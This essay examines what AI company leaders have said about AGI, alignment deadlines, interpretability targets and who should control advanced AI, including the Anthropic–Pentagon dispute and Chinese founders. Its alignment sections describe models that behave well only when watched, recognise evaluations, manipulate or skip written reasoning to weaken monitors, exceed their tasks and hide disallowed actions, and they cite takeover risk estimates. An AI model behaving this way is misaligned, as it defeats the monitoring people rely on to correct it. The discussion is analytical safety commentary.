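In "Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication" (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg explained why an organization might want a word like this. He argued against the assumption that good communicators always try to be clear. Vague wording can produce what he called "unified diversity", in which people endorse the same abstract goal while understanding it differently. It also makes change easier, since leaders can reinterpret a goal without giving it up, and it lets a speaker who is challenged say that the listener read too much into the words. Eisenberg did not think this was always dishonest. A hospital whose staff all believe in "the best care"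 may work better than one that insists on defining "best".

People with different aims can each interpret OpenAI's goal of AGI in their own way. An idealistic researcher can see it as a benefit to humanity, an investor as the most profitable product ever made, and someone worried about extinction as the danger the company exists to manage. People who disagreed could also accept the same AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI could value the protection it offered, while some Microsoft executives doubted that anyone could enforce it.

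Brockman's remarks at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 are a clear example of deniability, because they got OpenAI headlines without making a claim that anyone could prove false. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

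But people also abandon bad terms, and AGI was a poor concept before OpenAI's lawyers used it. Altman's complaint about its competing definitions was fair. Musser found that researchers disagree widely about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the first large language models already had it. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer the field, thinks current models don't qualify because they need so much data and computing power.

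What someone does after abandoning a poor term is better evidence of their motive than their complaints about it. Someone revising a term honestly should offer a more exact replacement, use it with every audience, and carry old promises over to the new term, including inconvenient ones. A speaker who benefits from the ambiguity would keep using the word to impress people but avoid it when it creates a duty. Internal documents could settle many cases, because executives who use a precise definition in private and a loose one in public have chosen to be vague.

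Amodei does fairly well by this standard, because he avoided "AGI" and listed properties that others can at least argue about. OpenAI's record is mixed. The April amendment is not a sign of evasion, since Microsoft had wanted the AGI clause removed and OpenAI lost a bargaining tool when it was. Altman called "AGI" unhelpful about a month before the companies signed a memorandum on new terms, which is consistent with either honest revision or strategic ambiguity. The profit test is more damaging, because OpenAI gave investors a dollar figure for AGI while its public definition referred to autonomy and valuable work. Thirteen months after Altman's remark, OpenAI also used the word to launch a product. On balance, strategic ambiguity explains OpenAI's use of the term better than honest revision does.

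### Promises that depend on AGI

A promise tied to AGI binds a company only if someone can say when AGI has arrived. This weakened the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. If a rival had been about to finish the office system described above, OpenAI could have denied in good faith that the system was AGI, and a DeepMind researcher could have disagreed just as sincerely.

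OpenAI's April 2026 principles dropped that promise and, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted, put less weight on AGI than the Charter did. That same month, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced AGI in their contract with dates and a payment cap. OpenAI did not replace the promise, although it could have, for example by naming a set of tests and an outside body to judge them.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did little to clarify what AGI means. The central question was whether OpenAI had betrayed a mission defined by AGI, yet The Information reported that the trial hardly discussed the concept directly. The judge barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks, reasoning that the case was about a charitable trust and not AI safety.

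The default during uncertainty also matters. Under the October 2025 contract, nothing changed until OpenAI declared AGI and the panel agreed. Anthropic used the opposite default for Claude Opus 4, adding stricter protections because it was unsure about the biological risk, without having to decide whether the model was AGI. Anthropic still judged its own model, but outsiders can ask what it tested and what result would have changed its mind. They can ask OpenAI the same questions about the capability limits it proposed later in 2026.

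## What leaders have claimed about solving alignment

In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027, a deadline that did not depend on anyone's definition of AGI. According to a footnote, success meant providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

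### OpenAI's Superalignment team

At the time, developers aligned chatbots largely by having people rate a model's answers and training the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Leike and Sutskever expected this to fail for superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge work that is too advanced for them to understand. They said that OpenAI had no solution for controlling such a system.

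Their plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To make the first such system trustworthy, the team would:

1. Train it with the help of other AI systems, which would assist in evaluating work that people find hard to judge.
2. Search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
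3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that the methods caught them.

In an interview soon afterwards, Leike said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans and doubted that anyone did. But he said people might only need to align the next generation of models, which he thought was substantially easier, and that generation could then help align the one after it.

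Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each generation has a 95% chance of being aligned when the previous one was, the chance that ten in a row are aligned is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%. These figures hold only if nobody catches and repairs a failure, so the plan depends heavily on good monitoring.

OpenAI promised its superalignment effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to that amount and instead relied on an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of it at the end. The announcement was also unclear about who would get the computing power. OpenAI første pledged it to the new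 team's effort, but later in the announcement pledged it to the problem as a whole, on which it expected "many teams to contribute".

The pledge was also certain to shrink as a share of the company's resources. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the team would get 20% of the total in the first year and only 2.5% in the fourth, on the most generous reading. On the reading of 5% a year, it would get about 0.6% in the fourth year. If most of the computing power was due at the end, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when the team ended after ten months.

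Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had come second to products and that their team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work across its research groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team and gave the members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Outsiders can check on a team with a deadline and a promised budget, but they can't do that once the work is spread over a whole company. A reorganization doesn't prove that a company is doing less safety work, though.

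### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Amodei thought it was needed because a deceptive system may behave well whenever someone is checking. He compared judging such a system by its behavior to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

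Researchers had already found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to recognizable concepts, which they call features. They had identified over 30 million in one medium-sized Claude model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so by that estimate they had found at most about 3%. They had also begun to trace how one feature triggers another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which leads to Austin. In one exercise, some researchers hid a flaw in a model and several other groups found it, a few with the help of interpretability tools.

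Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years, or by 2030 to 2035, interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. But he thought his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. If the diagnostic tool took until 2030, it would arrive at least three years after his early dates for powerful AI. He hoped export controls would give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability. Even a full two-year lead would not cover that gap. Powerful AI could come later, or the diagnostic tool sooner, but his dates support a stronger case for slowing down than the one he made.

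Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team used to focus on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has worked better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

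The change doesn't mean Anthropic has abandoned the 2027 target. Monitors that flag bad behavior are closer to the goal to "detect most model problems" than a complete map of a model would be. Lindsey also gave urgent reasons for the change, including cases of AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. But tools that can't serve as a primary defense do not yet detect most problems reliably, and 2027 is weeks away. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the target, because "most" requires counting all the problems in a model, including those nobody has found. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many an investigator finds, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to spot.

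Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for problems on which it could measure progress. Since two leading teams made this change, one company's impatience is a less likely explanation. An early objection also came from someone who had once shared Amodei's hope for highly reliable safeguards, in a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Finding no deception in a model is weak evidence that there is none unless researchers know how much of the model they can read.

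### What leaders said in late 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The phrase "for much longer" leaves room to continue at full speed for a while. He distinguished between goal alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what people ask of it, and value alignment, meaning that it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or it believes nobody is watching. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

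Pachocki says OpenAI's most urgent priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. This is close to the 2023 plan, but he did not give a deadline or commit a share of computing power. OpenAI has not yet built this researcher. According to company figures in Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and staff delegated very little high-level planning to the agents.

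Two days after Pachocki's essay, Hubinger wrote in his post backing Coxon that Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was not clearly on track to do so. Axios quoted the post in full, but a later Axios article restated his point as Anthropic having no plan to keep superintelligence under human control. That is a slightly different claim, because a company might be able to restrain a system it has failed to align.

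Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the next day. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate was several months to several years.

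In November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of the laboratories' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, so Christiano's estimate of the annual risk is roughly ten times as high, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

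Amodei sounded more hopeful that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. He thinks safe AI is possible, and said Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently". His view is compatible with Hubinger's, since someone can believe safe AI is possible without yet knowing how to build it.

The decision to keep building should depend on whether Anthropic will know how to make its next systems safe in time, not just on a belief that safety is possible. Taken literally, Amodei's condition for stopping is also very weak. Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, which probably nobody can show. The company was more cautious with Claude Opus 4, adding protections because it could not rule out a danger.

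### Three claims and the evidence for them

A leader who sounds hopeful about alignment may mean that today's models behave well, that alignment methods are improving, or that the methods will still work on superintelligence. Leaders often switch between these claims without saying so. In 2023 Leike and Sutskever based their optimism about superintelligence on promising early experiments, better metrics and the chance to study existing models. These are reasons to expect better methods, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods will work on a system people can't supervise.

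| Claim | What would support it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models behave well | Low rates of harmful behavior in real use, in data that outsiders can check | Good results on tests that a model can recognize as tests |
| Methods are improving | New methods that find or fix more failures than old ones in the most capable models | Success only on small models or on flaws that researchers planted |
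| The methods will work on superintelligence | Correct predictions, over several generations, of how well the methods will work on the next model, and a tested theory that explains why | Good behavior from models that people can still supervise |

Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol". That comparison does not show how often Astra misbehaves. Pachocki also described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went beyond their task and violated the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

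He gave the incident as an example of how one of the two main training methods can fail. Developers can reward good behavior while a model learns to complete tasks, which works well on average but may fail in situations unlike those in training. They can also train a model on text that encourages good values, but later training on very hard goals can teach it to compromise those values to achieve them. Pachocki thought this probably explained recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Astra may therefore be better aligned than Sol on average and still fail badly in unusual situations.

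Tests also have a statistical limit. If a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is close to e^(−3), or 0.05. A million tests without a failure are therefore compatible with three failures per million uses, or 3,000 a day at a billion daily uses. This bound holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

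Researchers at Anthropic have found a way to check whether a model is treating a situation as a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of a model. One describes the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain real information about the activity, but a fluent description can still be partly wrong.

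Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be an evaluation without saying so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Hubinger co-authored the paper, so he knew about this progress when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence.

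These results do not show that AI can invent new alignment methods, which OpenAI's plan requires. Pachocki defends the plan partly by arguing that past advances in alignment were closely tied to general progress in AI. Training on people's ratings, for example, was also key to building the early AI assistants. But he noted that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. An automated researcher can tell whether it is succeeding when people already know how to measure a failure, but has much less evidence otherwise.

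Meanwhile, one of the most important existing methods is getting weaker. Many models reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome and not the reasoning, which leaves the model with no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the text, and a monitor can then look for them there. Pachocki gave three reasons why this is becoming less dependable:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and the use of tools, which developers often have to supervise.
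- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Lindsey reported the last of these in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. So methods for reading a model's internal activity are improving while its written reasoning becomes less informative. It is unclear whether developers can see more of what their models are doing than they could a year ago. Safety also depends on how fast the models improve. Pachocki warned that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

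Nobody can test an alignment method on superintelligence before someone builds it, so any evidence until then has to be indirect. A good theory of how trained values carry over to unfamiliar situations would help a great deal, but Pachocki wrote that the field has no satisfactory one and is unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. OpenAI may therefore need more powerful AI to find out whether such AI is safe. This could still work if people can check the AI's research, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. But the AI has to be capable enough to help and still weak enough for people to oversee, and if Christiano's shorter estimates are right, that stage could last only months.

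OpenAI has until July 2027 to convince the safety community that it has solved the alignment problem, by the standard in its footnote. Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, is not yet convinced.

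## What leaders say about who should control AGI

A perfectly aligned system would do what the people in charge of it wanted, so solving alignment would make it more important who those people are. In June 2023, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Altman why anyone should trust him with so much power. "You shouldn't," he said. "No one person should be trusted here." He explained that he held no shares with extra votes and said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," according to Fast Company Middle East. Analytics India Magazine reported that he also thought the board should eventually be "democratised to include all of humanity".

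That month Sam Altman explained why OpenAI would not sell shares to the public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that on the way to superintelligence the company would probably make decisions "that public market investors would view very strangely". He wanted to be free of ordinary shareholders, which left a six-member board that included him as the main check on him.

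### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had unusual freedom to do so because, as Fortune (2023) explained, its directors answered to no shareholders, and the company's Charter stated that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Nadella, whose company had invested billions without getting a vote, told Bloomberg that "Surprises are bad" and asked for changes in how OpenAI was governed.

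Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. He was asked at Davos two months later about his old remark that the board could fire him, and replied, "The board did that", according to Fortune (2024). The philosopher Toby Ord was more critical in Guest and Meaker's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023), saying, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad".

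OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman but could not make the firing last. It controlled only the company, which was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft's computing power, and both could go elsewhere.

The directors also used their power badly. They gave staff almost no explanation, and Helen Toner, one of the four who voted for the dismissal, did not explain her reasons in detail until May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that after she co-published a paper rating Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, "Sam started lying to other board members" to push her out. By then the directors were already discussing whether to fire him. This is her account, but employees might have been slower to threaten to leave if they had heard it in November.

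So a better-prepared board might have won. But this dispute was about honesty, and a board would probably face more resistance if it tried to stop the release of a profitable model, because more money would be at stake. OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the directors of its for-profit company. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion and said it was on track for one of the largest share offerings ever. The offering would bring in the public investors whom Altman had wanted to keep away from decisions about superintelligence.

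### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' early emails public, and OpenAI published more in its own defense. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of these emails, opens with one Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He had asked governments to regulate every developer in his blog posts on machine intelligence a few months earlier, but in this email he wanted to influence which one got there first.

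In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. He feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

The following year, Musk's colleagues used the same phrase against him. According to OpenAI, the founders realized in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power. In July, Sutskever guessed that the hardware would end up costing less than $10 billion. Donors were likely to give far less than the company needed, so the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to run.

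On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that Brockman had also signed. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", as Futurism quotes it, and that the structure under discussion gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control. They replied that during the negotiation "you've shown to us that absolute control is extremely important to you", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment.

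OpenAI published its Charter seven months later, promising to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" without suggesting whose power. The founders' best-known public warnings from these years were about machines escaping human control, but in private they also feared that one of them might become a dictator. Altman did not hint at this fear in his blog posts, nor did Musk in his speech about the demon.

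The emails are imperfect evidence because lawyers and OpenAI chose many of them to win an argument, and Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining when they wrote theirs. But Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman six years later fits what he wrote, although he soon said he regretted the vote.

### The trial in Oakland

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk asked the court to move up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit, remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. If he had won, a federal judge would have decided who ran one of the world's leading AI companies.

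On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Fortune (2026) reported that she also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of the charitable trust.

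The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that an appeal would have to challenge the finding about when Musk knew of the alleged harm. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied. His conduct since 2017 weakens his complaint about concentrated power, because xAI is now part of a rocket company he controls.

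### Amodei on the power of AI companies

Amodei has been unusually willing to describe his own position as a problem. In February 2026 he said on an Indian podcast, "not for the first time", that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was becoming concentrated in the AI industry. He said this concentration had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", with "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading the AI companies. Fortune (2026) quotes more of the interview.

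Amodei had gone further in his January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". After discussing authoritarian governments that might use AI to seize or keep power, he wrote that it was "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company", but that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Axios quotes the start of his explanation, that these companies control large data centers and train the models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

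Leaders who say they have too much power change little unless they give some of it to others. Anthropic's way of sharing power is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, rising in stages to a majority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit.

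This is a better design than OpenAI's in one respect. Investors still elect some directors, so they are less likely to be taken by surprise, while people with nothing to gain from a higher share price can choose the majority. But it has several limits:

- The trustees choose directors and do not run the company, so they can't themselves halt a training run.
- Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.
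- The trustees choose their own successors. The trust may restrain investors and Amodei, but the public has no say in it.

It also doesn't address the weakness exposed at OpenAI in November 2023. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most of the staff followed him to a rival, they would face the same bad choice as OpenAI's board.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The most serious contest over control so far has been between Anthropic and the US government. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to fire. The terms did allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*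 (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treats these facts as undisputed.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He objected to the law as well as the model on surveillance, because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

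On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Two days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The government did more than cancel a contract. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phaseout. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even work unrelated to defense. He then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the label has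 cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Who should have had the last word

The case for the government is accountability, since voters can replace a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued that a company can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, a company executive could have been deciding on a military operation by phone, which supports the accountability argument.

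But "veto" is the wrong word for most of what Anthropic did, because declining one kind of work and offering to help the customer find another supplier doesn't stop the work. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, and Google later accepted a term allowing any lawful purpose. The government had a real interest in not depending on a reluctant supplier during the months it takes to switch, but it could have protected that interest by switching.

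"Elected government" can mean Congress as well as the defense secretary. "All lawful uses" protects Americans from surveillance only as well as the law does, and if Amodei is right that the law is out of date, Congress could fix it. A statute on AI surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, whereas Anthropic's terms bound it only while it used Claude. Even then, Anthropic could not see what the military did with the model.

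Amodei thinks companies like his have too much power and wants democracies to have the strongest military AI, yet he was telling an elected government what it could not do with his product. In his January essay, he reconciles these views by calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". That position is defensible, but the essay is a weak basis for enforcing it because nobody elected him.

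### Two rulings and a pending petition

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The law behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

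On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which the majority read as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They noted that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" limits on how a customer may use its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to obey or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes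 both opinions at length.

The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court thought the government had acted simply because the company had refused a contract term. Lin's conclusion is more convincing. Michael's memorandum justifying the label listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael also wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here", which he would be unlikely to tell someone he suspected of sabotage. In April White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Anthropic's Mythos model.

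Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in November. The second label stands until the full court agrees to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

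### Four answers

| Who should control AGI | Who has favored it | What it could prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Altman in 2023; Anthropic, with its trust | A chief executive or investors acting alone | Who checks the board, and whether staff and investors will let it act |
| Elected governments | Altman in his 2023 testimony; Hegseth, for military use | Companies making public decisions that nobody voted for | What stops a government from abusing AI itself |
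| International bodies | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in 2023; Altman and Amodei before the UN Security Council in 2026 | A race between countries, or one country dominating the rest | Who enforces the rules against a powerful state |
| Wide distribution to users | Zuckerberg in his 2025 essay; Altman in April 2026 | One person or group being the only one with advanced AI | Misuse by some of the users, and who controls the underlying model |

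Wide distribution, which sounds the most democratic of these options, can give people access to a model without giving them control over it. A billion people can use ChatGPT without having any say in how OpenAI trains the next version or whether it withdraws the current one. Releasing models openly, which Zuckerberg was already backing away from in his essay, would give users real control but make misuse harder to stop. Even if only one user in ten million wanted to kill many people, there would be a hundred such users among a billion.

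Leaders can combine these answers, as Altman did in 2023 when he asked for both national licensing and international standards. They rarely mention the courts, even though in 2026 one judge could have broken up OpenAI and another stopped a president from banning Anthropic across the government.

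## Company leaders in China, Europe and other countries

American leaders often cite competition with China as a reason to hurry. The heads of Chinese AI companies rarely discuss catastrophic risk in public, although several talk about building AGI as openly as Altman does. The best-known warning from a leading Chinese AI company came from a DeepSeek researcher who was standing in for the founder.

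### DeepSeek's founder and his researcher

Liang Wenfeng made his money running High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, and started DeepSeek in 2023. When an interviewer asked him in May 2023 why a fund would want to build large AI models, he called AGI "probably one of the hardest things we can do next", according to the translation in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). In July 2024 he told the same publication that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that it would not switch to closed models. He said its problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates that interview, notes that the company's mission statement mentions curiosity about AGI but not safety or the stakes for humanity.

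Liang said much more in a four-hour online meeting with investors in 2026. A transcript leaked that summer, and The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology, translated parts of it. Liang has not confirmed that the transcript is accurate. In it, he says DeepSeek is "quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI", and that the first purpose of each new model is to help build the next one. He thought progress might become non-linear once AI sped up research, though he did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment.

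This is the recursive self-improvement that Altman warned about in 2015, presented as a business plan. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. That omission reveals more than public silence would, because Liang thought he was speaking privately. He was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. But he was also raising money from people who mostly wanted to hear about chips, revenue and research, so the meeting is better evidence of his priorities than of his beliefs.

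On 7 November 2025, the founders of five other technology companies from Hangzhou took the stage at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the Chinese government organizes. Liang sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) has the fullest English version of what Chen said. He divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different role in each:

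- **The next three to five years:** people and AI enjoy a "honeymoon period", and companies should be "evangelists" for the technology.
- **Five to ten years ahead:** AI begins to replace some workers, and companies should be "whistle-blowers" who warn which jobs and skills are at risk.
- **Ten to twenty years ahead:** AI may replace most human work and destabilize society, and companies must be "guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild the social order.

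RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, translates the last role as "defender" but gives the same dates. It also quotes Chen as being "extremely positive about the technology" but pessimistic about its effect on society. In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, the columnist Thorbecke (2025) wrote that the warning touched on a topic Beijing had "spent years trying to bury".

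Chen was mainly talking about jobs, but he also said AI could become an independent intelligence that surpasses people. He did not describe a machine that escapes control or kills anyone, though a breakdown of the social order would itself be a catastrophe. His timetable is convenient for DeepSeek, because the company would not have to become a guardian until 2035 at the earliest, and Liang already wants AI to help build its successors.

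### Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba

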